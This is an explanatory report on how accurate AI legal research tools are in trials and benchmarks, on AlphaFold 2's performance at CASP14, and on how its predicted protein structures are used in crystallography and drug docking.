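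People make mistakes in legal research too. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI compared several legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers and found that the AI systems were at least as accurate (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). One question required a survey of the law in all 50 states. Vals AI (2025) reports that the lawyers and ChatGPT both answered it correctly but relied on a handful of public sources instead of authoritative ones.

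### Experiments with law students

Early experiments with GPT-4 gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, though a tool that makes mistakes can still be useful if the person using it catches them. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. Its help significantly improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not their complex essays.

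Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial with realistic legal tasks. The graders didn't know which students had used AI. Students with GPT-4, which could pass the bar exam, worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. OpenAI's o1-preview is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and Vincent AI is a legal research tool that uses RAG. The 127 participants were law students at Minnesota and Michigan. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, and the researchers assigned the tools to tasks at random. Working lawyers helped develop the six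 tasks, which included analysing a complaint, writing a persuasive letter and drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results from the first version of the paper:

| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, where it improved | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time, in five of six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
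| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

Quality improved in four of the six tasks. Most of the gain was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, but o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional task. The evidence on whether the tools made the work more accurate was mixed.

Hallucinations were rare with both tools. In about 250 assignments completed with each, there were 3 with Vincent AI and 11 with the other tool. Students working without AI had roughly as many as those using Vincent AI. The lower number for Vincent AI fits the idea that looking up sources reduces hallucinations, although chance could account for some of the difference.

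The productivity figures are harder to interpret. The first version of the paper reported gains of 34% to 140%, and the published version gives 50% to 130%. If productivity means quality per hour, o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving would combine to a gain of only 78% ($1.28/0.72 \approx 1.78$). The higher figures probably depend on how the researchers averaged the results, so the separate figures for time and quality are a better guide. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the study, and the makers of the tools provided free access but no money.

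A later trial at Minnesota tested whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. About 100 students each summarized the law from a set of sources, and those using AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Everyone then wrote a memo applying the law to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used AI earlier still did better, perhaps because they had started with a better summary. Finally, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

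Law students are convenient to study, but an unhelpful suggestion harms their work less than it would harm the work of a lawyer with 20 years' experience in a field. In trials with programmers, AI tools brought large gains on small, new tasks but slowed experts down on projects they knew well. Experienced lawyers could show a similar pattern, but none of the legal trials included them.

### Law school exams and complete legal tasks

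Newer models have done much better than GPT-4 on law school exams. Professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's o3 their final exams in spring 2025 and graded it on the same curve as their students. It received three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, according to The Faculty Lounge's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+* (2025). Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo's grades would have ranged from B+ to D.

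ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 when the Maryland professors repeated the test in 2026. o3 already had an A+ on three of the eight exams, which left little or no room for improvement on those, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that progress in legal reasoning has stopped.

The same problem affects LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks. In October 2026 the top three models scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February, was fourth.

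Models still differ in how well they handle longer tasks. For *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 15 practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 research questions, spending about four hours on each. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer got credit only if it met every criterion for its question, nine on average, and every source it cited passed a check.

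Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. It earned 85.4% of the available points with partial credit, so most of its answers were largely right but incomplete. Across all the models, about 41% of the failures missed at least one of the most important criteria, such as the central legal conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which ranked high on LegalBench, got only 20.8% of its answers fully correct and came tenth out of 13. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, since a model's score on short questions was a poor guide to whether it could complete a research assignment.

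The claim that models are good at recall needs more qualification. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 63.0% of the points, but only 8.7% of its answers were fully correct. It knew a lot of law, but rarely enough of the specific authorities to answer fully without looking them up. The best models also lost the most when they couldn't search, so their lead came mainly from finding and reading sources.

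A benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, is closer to an associate's work. The model receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a finished document. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that the best model completed 7.1% of the tasks, at about $51 each, when the benchmark came out in May 2026. By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 27.1% at about $11 per task, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. Some of that rise may come from changes to the test, including the removal of 17 criteria that no model could have met.

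Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual criteria but failed almost three-quarters of the tasks, because missing one criterion fails the whole task. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 35 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only 27% of the time ($0.963^{35} \approx 0.27$). A supervising lawyer might be able to quickly fix a draft that missed only a few criteria, but would first have to find what was wrong.

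Both leaderboards list only models, so they can't show how often a lawyer would meet the same standard. Grading legal work is also partly subjective. In a check of the grading for Legal Research Bench, attorneys agreed about 88% of the time on whether an answer was fully correct.

### How many lawyers use AI

Lawyers have adopted AI quickly despite these errors. According to figures collected by Magesh and colleagues, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun using some form of AI by January 2024, and 14% of 1,200 UK lawyers surveyed around that time said they used generative AI at least weekly. By 2026, most legal professionals were using general-purpose AI tools at work. Hicks reports that 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms between academic years, said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier. Some of them will return to law schools that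 restrict it, such as Berkeley's, which now bars AI for most coursework.

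## AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 protein structure assessment

Biologists can test a predicted protein structure by comparing it atom by atom with one measured in a laboratory. CASP, a blind assessment held every two years, does this for predictions from many research groups. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well at the 14th round, CASP14, that the organisers declared part of a 50-year-old problem solved.

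### Proteins and their shapes

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, such as speeding up chemical reactions, contracting muscles and detecting light. Each protein is a chain of hundreds or thousands of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds and are called residues once they are part of a chain. Because the chain folds up, residues far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other, as *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* explains.

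A protein's function depends largely on its folded shape. An enzyme, for example, may work because folding brings certain residues together in a pocket that fits a particular molecule. Knowing the structure can help chemists design a drug to block that pocket, or help doctors understand why a patient's mutation causes disease.

Most known structures come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and calculate the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein and combine electron microscope images of them. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) uses a strong magnetic field to estimate distances between atoms, usually in smaller proteins in solution. Finding one structure can take months or years, and some proteins are very hard to crystallise.

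Protein sequences are much easier to get than structures because biologists can read them from DNA. According to Google DeepMind, public databases in late 2020 contained about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 structures, or roughly one structure for every thousand sequences.

### Three questions about protein folding

In 1972, the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in a Nobel Prize speech that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. If so, a computer should be able to work out the structure from the sequence. This is one of three questions that people often call "the protein folding problem". As *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (2012) sets out, they are:

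- What final shape does a given sequence take?
- How does the chain get there so quickly?
- Which physical forces make that shape more stable than the alternatives?

The speed of folding puzzled scientists because a protein chain can bend in so many ways. In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a typical protein has $10^{300}$ possible arrangements, far too many to try in the lifetime of the universe, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds. The usual explanation is that the chain's energy tends to drop as it folds, so thermal motion carries it towards its final shape without a random search.

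A simulation of all the forces between the atoms could in principle answer all three questions. By 2012, researchers had accurately folded a few small proteins this way, but larger ones require enormous calculations. AlphaFold 2 predicts only the final shape, not how the chain folds, and it learns from known structures and sequences instead of calculating the forces.

### How CASP works

In the early 1990s, researchers often reported successful predictions of protein structures, but their methods tended to fail on other proteins. Some researchers may have known the structures beforehand, according to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994 to test prediction methods fairly.

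The targets are proteins whose structures are not yet public. Research groups usually have three weeks to predict them, while automatic servers have 72 hours. A group can submit up to five predictions for each target. The assessors see a number instead of the group's name. DeepMind was group 427, but Lupas says in Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* that most people guessed who it was because its predictions were so accurate.

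The target structures are unpublished, so a program can't have trained on them, but it can train on the structures of related proteins. The organisers therefore sort the targets into four classes of difficulty. Targets in the easiest class have a close relative of known structure that a program can use as a template, while those in the hardest class, free modelling, have no detectable relative of known structure.

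For CASP14, 97 groups from 19 countries submitted more than 67,000 predictions (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Laboratories supplied 52 structures of proteins and protein complexes in time for the assessment. The organisers divided the single-protein targets into 96 units for scoring. Many were domains, which are parts of a protein chain that fold into their own compact shapes.

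### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. To calculate it, a program superimposes the predicted structure on the measured one and checks how far each residue is from its true place, using the position of one carbon atom in the residue's backbone. The distances are in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If $P_d$ is the percentage of residues within $d$ ångströms of their true place, then:

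$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If 60% of the residues are within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is (60 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4, or 85. A residue 3 Å out of place counts towards two of the four percentages, so it gets half credit.

Biologists more often use the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the square root of the average squared distance. It can be misleading when a prediction is mostly right. If 90 residues in a chain of 100 are 0.5 Å out of place and the other ten, a loose tail, are 20 Å out, the RMSD is 6.3 Å. That suggests a poor prediction, but the GDT_TS is 90.

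Lupas and colleagues, who were among the CASP14 assessors, give a rough guide to the scores. Random predictions score about 20, a score of 50 means that the overall fold is right, and 70 means that the structure is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, more and more of the details are correct. Moult informally treats about 90 as competitive with experiment, because measured structures contain errors too, while Lupas and colleagues put the threshold at 95. GDT_TS does not measure the accuracy of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another and are often responsible for a protein's chemical activity.

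### Slow progress until 2018

At CASP1 in 1994, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. Programs then got better at finding distantly related proteins to use as templates, but overall progress largely stalled from 2002 to 2016.

The next advance came from comparing related proteins. Proteins that share an ancestor usually keep the same fold even after their sequences have become very different. Biologists line up these sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row per protein and one column per position in the chain. If positions 12 and 87 touch in the folded protein, for example, a mutation that puts a larger residue at position 12 may stop the protein from working unless a smaller one appears at position 87. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a program that finds this pattern in the table can guess that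 they touch.

Two positions can also change together without touching, for example because both touch a third. Early methods analyzed one pair at a time and couldn't distinguish these indirect links from real contacts. For about 14 years, only around 20% of the long-range contacts that CASP groups predicted most confidently were correct. Statistical methods that analyzed all the pairs at once raised this to almost 50% in 2016, and neural networks raised it to about 70% in 2018.

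DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its original AlphaFold used a neural network to predict the distances between residues, and then a separate program to find a structure that fitted them. It came first, with the best prediction for about a third of the targets. In that round, the scores of the best predictions for the hardest class of targets rose from around 40 to over 60. DeepMind tried to improve this system but got stuck, so it designed a new one.

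### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the new system. AlphaFold first searches large databases for sequences related to the target, including a database of 2.2 billion sequences that DeepMind's team released publicly. It also looks for known structures of related proteins, but it can work without them.

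AlphaFold 2 stores its information about the target protein in two tables. The sequence table is a version of the multiple sequence alignment. The pair table has a cell for every pair of residues in the target, so a protein with 300 residues has 90,000 cells. Each cell contains a list of numbers that comes to describe how the two residues relate to each other in space.

A network called the Evoformer then updates both tables in a series of 48 blocks. It uses attention, a calculation also found in language models, in which each entry draws on other entries and the network computes how much weight to give each one. A block passes information from the sequence table to the pair table by multiplying the entries for two positions in each row and adding the results across all rows, which can show whether the positions change together. The pair table in turn affects how much weight the network gives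 each position when it next processes the sequences.

Earlier methods usually reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions before predicting anything. AlphaFold processes the sequences repeatedly, so it can use a rough estimate of which parts of the protein are close together to interpret a pattern that was ambiguous at first.

The Evoformer also uses the fact that distances in a real object have to be consistent. If residue A is 5 Å from B, and B is 6 Å from C, then A can't be more than 11 Å from C. The triangle updates therefore revise the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and repeat this with every other residue in place of B. The programmers arranged the calculation around triangles, but the network learned how to use them from examples, without a programmed rule about distances.

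Next, the structure module turns the tables into positions in space. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece and starts with all the pieces at the same point, facing the same way. It then repeatedly moves and rotates them. The pieces don't have to stay joined in a chain during this process, so the module can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. Small networks predict the angles of the side chains. At the end, a conventional physics program repairs any impossible bonds, though this doesn't make the structure more accurate by the usual scores.

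AlphaFold then feeds its results back into the network, which the team calls recycling. It makes four passes in all, according to *FastFold* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to show the predicted shape after each block. For LmrP, a protein that transports molecules across a cell membrane, the network found the right structure within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, it kept rearranging the structure through nearly all the blocks.

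AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which predicts how well the distances around that residue will match those in the real structure. Jumper and colleagues checked the scores on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data. The correlation between a chain's average confidence and its actual accuracy was 0.76, and chains with a confidence of 80 had an average accuracy of about 79. Biologists can therefore use the score to identify predictions that are likely to be bad before anyone has measured the protein.

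### Training data and size

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. DeepMind's announcement gave the number as about 170,000, roughly the size of the whole archive in late 2020. The published method uses only structures released by 30 April 2018, so the actual number was probably somewhat lower.

The main measure of error in training is how far the predicted atoms are from their true positions when the predicted and true structures are aligned on each residue in turn. Because the network predicts atom positions from sequences, training can adjust every part of it to improve the final structure. The original AlphaFold's network was trained only to predict distances.

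The team also found ways to learn from proteins whose structures nobody had measured. They hid some entries in the sequence table and had the network fill them in, much as a language model learns from missing words. They also used an early version of AlphaFold to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network on a mixture of three-quarters predicted structures and one-quarter measured structures, which made it considerably more accurate.

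AlphaFold 2 has only 93 million parameters, according to Cheng and colleagues. Their figures imply that GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, is 16 times as large, with about 1.5 billion. The largest Codex model was about 130 times as large as AlphaFold 2, and AlphaCode about 440 times. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, which DeepMind called a modest amount of computing by the standards of the time.

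AlphaFold is harder to run than one would expect from its small parameter count, because the pair table grows with the square of the protein's length and some steps need memory that grows with the cube. Such a small network probably could not have done so well without training data from decades of laboratory work and a design built around the geometry of proteins.

### The CASP14 results

AlphaFold's median GDT_TS was 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the free modelling class. Other groups scored higher on only four targets. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* that its predictions scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains and above 70 on 87, counting the best of the five predictions for each.

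The lead over the next best method was large on several measures:

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error, all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 90.8 |

A z-score measures how many standard deviations a group's result on a target is above the average for all groups. CASP14 ranked groups by the sum of their z-scores across all targets. AlphaFold's total works out to about 2.7 standard deviations above average per domain. Its results stood out from the rest much more than the runner-up's did, but the figure doesn't mean that AlphaFold was 2.7 times as accurate.

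The lead grew as the targets became harder. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, compares AlphaFold with David Baker's group at the University of Washington, one of the strongest academic teams. It uses the TM-score, a measure of similarity between whole structures that runs from 0 to 1:

| Class of target | AlphaFold 2 | Baker group |
|---|---|---|
| Close template available | 0.95 | 0.84 |
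| Template harder to use | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Only remote relatives known | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Free modelling | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Published figures for AlphaFold's typical error range from 0.96 Å to 3.8 Å because people calculated it in different ways. The lowest figure leaves out the worst 5% of residues in each target. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020) reports a median backbone error of 1.6 Å with all residues included. Blopig, the blog of a protein research group at Oxford, calculated a mean of 3.8 Å over all submitted targets, although 86% of them were under 5 Å. A few very large errors can raise the mean a lot, so the median is a better guide to a typical prediction.

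The result was also a big jump by CASP's standards. The trend line for the best scores on the hardest targets rose from just above 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020. In 2018, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who took part in CASP14, had expected scores above 90 for most targets to take another ten years. By 2020, several other groups had overtaken the original AlphaFold, and automatic servers performed about as well as it had.

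### Could the results be misleading?

Some of the assessors found the results hard to believe. In August 2020, one of them remarked that group 427 was either close to solving the folding problem or cheating. Lupas's laboratory could test this with a membrane protein whose structure nobody knew, so DeepMind could not have copied the answer. The laboratory had X-ray data on the protein but had been unable to turn them into a structure for almost ten years, because that calculation needs a fairly accurate model of the protein as a starting point. It gave the protein to CASP as a target, and AlphaFold's prediction was good enough to solve the structure in half an hour. Other groups' predictions had the right overall shape but were too inaccurate in the details to use.

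The organisers found that the CASP14 targets were harder than those in the previous few rounds, so easy targets are unlikely to explain AlphaFold's accuracy. AlphaFold also did well outside CASP. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 recent protein chains with no close template in the training data, and the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is higher than the 0.96 Å at CASP14, partly because they scored whole chains, in which two accurately predicted domains can be at the wrong angle to each other.

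DeepMind's researchers helped the program with a few targets. The most difficult was an enzyme with 2,180 residues, and AlphaFold at first wrongly predicted that parts of it were unfolded. The team predicted sections of the enzyme separately and used those predictions as templates for the whole. Work on this and two other targets raised the average score over all domains by 1.14 points. By the end of the assessment, an improved version did practically as well without help, so these interventions explain very little of the lead.

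One of AlphaFold's worst results was a score of about 50 on a protein from a bacterial flagellum, the tail that a bacterium uses to swim. Dozens of copies of this protein interlock, and each copy's shape depends heavily on its neighbours. CASP asked for the structure of a single copy and did not tell the groups how the copies fit together.

The transport protein LmrP switches between two shapes, one open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. At first, all five of AlphaFold's predictions showed nearly the same shape. The researchers suspected a problem and got the program to produce the other shape, which was closer to the structure the laboratory had measured. They couldn't have known which shape to expect from the sequence alone, because a molecule bound inside the protein was holding it open to the outside.

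In other cases, the measured structure may have been wrong. AlphaFold did badly on a target whose structure came from NMR, but other researchers reanalysed the laboratory data and got a new structure that matched AlphaFold's prediction with a score of 89. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also found that agreement was lower where the X-ray data were less detailed. When predictions are this good, a score below 100 may reflect an error in either the prediction or the experiment.

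### Is the problem solved?

Moult told reporters that "in some sense the problem is solved". In their official account, Kryshtafovych and colleagues write more specifically that computers can now calculate accurate structures from sequences, "at least for single, ordered, proteins". An ordered protein has a definite shape, which many proteins or parts of proteins lack.

The structural biologist Stephen Curry objected to the stronger claims within days, on the blog Occam's Typewriter (2020). Only about two-thirds of the predictions were comparable to experiment, and Curry pointed out that DeepMind hadn't known which ones until the assessors checked them against the measured structures. He suggested that nobody would buy a satnav that was right 67% of the time.

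Ten days later, Curry withdrew the satnav remark because GDT_TS broadly reflects how close each prediction is to the real structure. That only partly answers the original objection, since nobody can calculate GDT_TS without knowing the real structure. AlphaFold's own confidence scores address the objection better. At CASP14, the accuracy of its error estimates was 0.91 out of 1.

Curry's stronger point was about precision. Chemists who study reactions or design drugs want to know atomic positions to within about 0.3 Å, but the best of AlphaFold's predictions had an error of 0.9 Å over all atoms, so the CASP14 results didn't show that it could replace experiments in drug design. Crystallographers did use CASP14 predictions to solve several difficult structures, which showed that AlphaFold could help with experiments.

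Curry also noted that AlphaFold 2 couldn't reliably predict proteins that form part of a larger complex. AlQuraishi agreed that this was a gap but thought most of the remaining cases were engineering problems. Nobody had known before CASP14 whether accurate prediction was possible with the available data, but researchers now had a working method to extend. DeepMind's later AlphaFold 3 predicts complexes.

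Another objection is that AlphaFold uses the sequences of related proteins, which a folding protein has no access to. Anfinsen's idea suggests that one sequence should be enough to predict a structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that on CASP14's hardest targets, accuracy didn't fall when there were fewer related sequences. ORF8 had only about two dozen, and the best prediction still scored 87. But in a much larger test, Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when there were fewer than about 30. When they repeated CASP14 without two of their largest sequence collections, the average score fell by 6.1 points, with most of the loss on a few targets. AlphaFold is sometimes accurate with very little evolutionary information, but it generally needs some.

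Despite these limits, Moult's statement is fair if "the problem" means predicting the final shape of an ordinary single protein with enough known relatives. *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (Agard, Bowman and colleagues, 2022) said that predicted structures were becoming the usual starting point for many protein scientists. Headlines announcing that AI had solved "protein folding" overstated the result, because AlphaFold doesn't show how the chain reaches its final shape. Folding@home, a project that simulates moving proteins on volunteers' computers, made this point in *Protein folding and related problems remain unsolved despite AlphaFold’s advance*. Researchers are still studying the folding process. *Many Ways Out*, a 2026 paper on how proteins unfold, argues that the traditional picture of a single jump between folded and unfolded states is completely unrealistic.

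It is harder to say how much physics AlphaFold has learned. In several CASP14 proteins, it correctly predicted the shape of the sites that hold zinc atoms or haem, the iron-containing group found in blood, even though its predictions didn't include the zinc or haem. A real force calculation would have needed them, so AlphaFold probably recognised the kind of site from similar proteins. But it can also assess structures without any related sequences. *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* reports that when AlphaFold was given structures other programs had predicted for CASP14, its confidence scores picked out good ones more reliably than any of the ranking methods entered in CASP14. AlphaFold must therefore have learned something general about which structures are plausible, though this doesn't show which forces make them stable.

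## AlphaFold's predictions in biology and drug discovery

CASP14 tested AlphaFold 2 on fewer than 100 protein domains. Biologists wanted structures for the proteins they were working on, so in 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute began publishing predictions for whole species at a time. These predictions have been very useful to people who need a protein's general shape or a starting point for an experiment. They have helped less with finding drugs, because a structure alone doesn't show which molecules will bind to the protein or how strongly.

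### The public database

The first release of the AlphaFold database had more than 360,000 predicted structures from 21 species, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. That was about twice the number of measured structures in the Protein Data Bank. The database grew to about 200 million structures in 2022, and Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*, report that it covered over 214 million protein sequences. It then fell several years behind the main catalogue of known proteins. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, describe an update that brought it back in line with the catalogue, and count about 4.5 million users.

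A structure in the database may be reliable in some parts and useless in others, and AlphaFold's confidence scores help to tell them apart. In human proteins, 36% of residues score above 90, which counts as very high confidence, and 42% score below 70, which counts as low. In proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, 73% of residues score above 90.

Some of the confident predictions cover proteins that biologists could already model from a related protein with a known structure. *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* found that, across 11 species, AlphaFold added predictions for an average of 44% of residues. Only about half of those residues had confidence scores above 70, and a quarter had scores above 90. For human proteins, Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, estimate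 that coverage rose from 48% to 76%, counting measured structures and models based on relatives as well as AlphaFold's.

### Predictions compared with crystal data

Researchers usually check AlphaFold's predictions against structures that laboratories have deposited in the Protein Data Bank. But a deposited structure is also an interpretation. Crystallographers use X-ray data to calculate an electron density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are, and then fit a model of the atoms to it. They may misplace atoms where the map is unclear, so some scientists argued that AlphaFold could be more accurate than the structures used to judge it.

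Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental electron density maps. They recalculated the maps for 215 crystal structures deposited between December 2021 and May 2022, without using the deposited models, and kept the 102 best maps for most of the analysis. The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with these maps, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions. The team had used AlphaFold to help calculate the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

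They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its place in the deposited model. For comparison, they took pairs of measured structures in which the same protein had formed two different kinds of crystal:

| Residues compared | Median difference | More than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| Confidence 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| Confidence 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
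| Confidence below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in another crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even AlphaFold's most confident predictions differ from experiment about twice as much as two experiments differ from each other. An error of 0.6 Å hardly matters when comparing distantly related proteins, whose structures may differ by 2 or 3 Å, but it matters more when working out how a drug touches a protein. The large errors in 10% of these confident predictions may be the more serious problem, since the confidence score gives no warning of them. In an enzyme from a coral, for example, AlphaFold was very confident about a stretch of six residues that fits the experimental map poorly.

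Some of the error comes from slight bending over the whole protein or from domains at the wrong angle. Correcting for this raised the average correlation with the maps from 0.56 to 0.67, still far below that of the deposited models.

Side chains were also less accurate than in measured structures. Of those that AlphaFold predicted with at least moderate confidence, about 20% differed clearly from the deposited model and 7% were incompatible with the map, compared with 6% and 2% in the pairs of measured structures. AlphaFold did no better on the residues that matter most to biologists. Of the 733 that the original researchers had discussed in their papers, 53 (also 7%) were incompatible with the map.

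Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that biologists should treat predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm important details by experiment. Their sample was easy, with very high confidence scores for 86% of its residues, so the average prediction in the database is probably less accurate. However, many low-confidence residues in human proteins belong to regions with no fixed shape, which an experiment often couldn't show either.

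### A structure solved with AlphaFold's help

AlphaFold has made it easier to determine protein structures by X-ray crystallography. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. Crystallographers need both to calculate a map of the protein. In a method called molecular replacement, they take the known structure of a similar protein, work out which position in the crystal best fits the measurements, and use the phases calculated from it as a first estimate. When no similar structure was known, they had to get the phases from extra measurements, but they can now use AlphaFold's prediction as the starting structure instead.

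One of the 215 structures, 7vgm, shows how this works. The original researchers had solved it from an extra signal in the X-ray data. Terwilliger and colleagues removed that signal and started again from the protein's sequence:

1. AlphaFold predicted the structure without using any known structure as a template.
2. The team trimmed the prediction and used it for molecular replacement, which gave a first map.
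3. Their software rebuilt the model to fit the map and ran AlphaFold again, repeating this to improve both.

In the region examined closely, the final map matched every side chain in the deposited model, which was not used in the work. The map also showed errors in AlphaFold's first prediction. That prediction placed the side chain of residue 32, which the original researchers had singled out as important, 3.9 Å out of position, where the map shows almost no electron density.

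*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes software that automates these steps. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review from Google DeepMind, cites new crystal structures that researchers solved with AlphaFold after every search model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. The two main software packages for crystallography now accept AlphaFold predictions directly.

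It is harder to say how much AlphaFold has increased the output of biology as a whole. The database's 4.5 million users show very high demand, but a visit to the site may not lead to a discovery. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on structure prediction (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026). The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins.

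### Proteins without a single fixed shape

Many proteins, including the CASP14 target LmrP, change shape as they work. AlphaFold usually predicts only one of the shapes, according to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*, and it can make proteins look more rigid than they are, partly because most of its training structures came from crystals.

CASP16, the 2024 round, included ten targets with two or more distinct shapes. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report that the assessors counted five as partial successes, and all five had partial templates among known structures. Groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target, a porin. This barrel-shaped protein has parts of its wall bent inwards to touch another molecule. Most groups used some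 version of AlphaFold, so difficulty with multiple shapes is a weakness of the whole field and not only of DeepMind's program.

Disordered regions have no stable shape, and the best description of one is a list of many shapes and how often each occurs. A low confidence score suggests that a region may be disordered, but it doesn't describe how the region moves. CASP16 tested predictions of this movement on two versions of a flexible link, six residues long, between two parts of a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes for each version. The organisers compared the submissions with two kinds of laboratory measurement, and none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both.

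### Fitting drugs into predicted structures

Most drugs are small molecules that bind to a particular protein. Chemists look for them with docking software, which tries a molecule in many positions against a protein's surface and estimates how strongly it would bind in each. Docking needs a protein structure, so a free database of 200 million structures looked like a huge opportunity.

In *Benchmarking AlphaFold‐enabled molecular docking predictions for antibiotic discovery*, Wong, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) screened 39,128 compounds and found 218 that stopped *E. coli* from growing. To find out which proteins these compounds attack, they used software to dock each one into AlphaFold's predicted structures of 296 proteins that the bacterium needs to survive. The docking software predicted that 187 of the 218 compounds, or 86%, would bind strongly to at least three proteins. But it predicted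 the same for 86 of 100 compounds that hadn't stopped the bacteria from growing.

The team then tested all 218 compounds in the laboratory to see which of them blocked each of 12 of the proteins. They scored the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (auROC). For a given protein, this is the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen compound that blocks the protein above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.48, with individual proteins ranging from 0.18 to 0.71.

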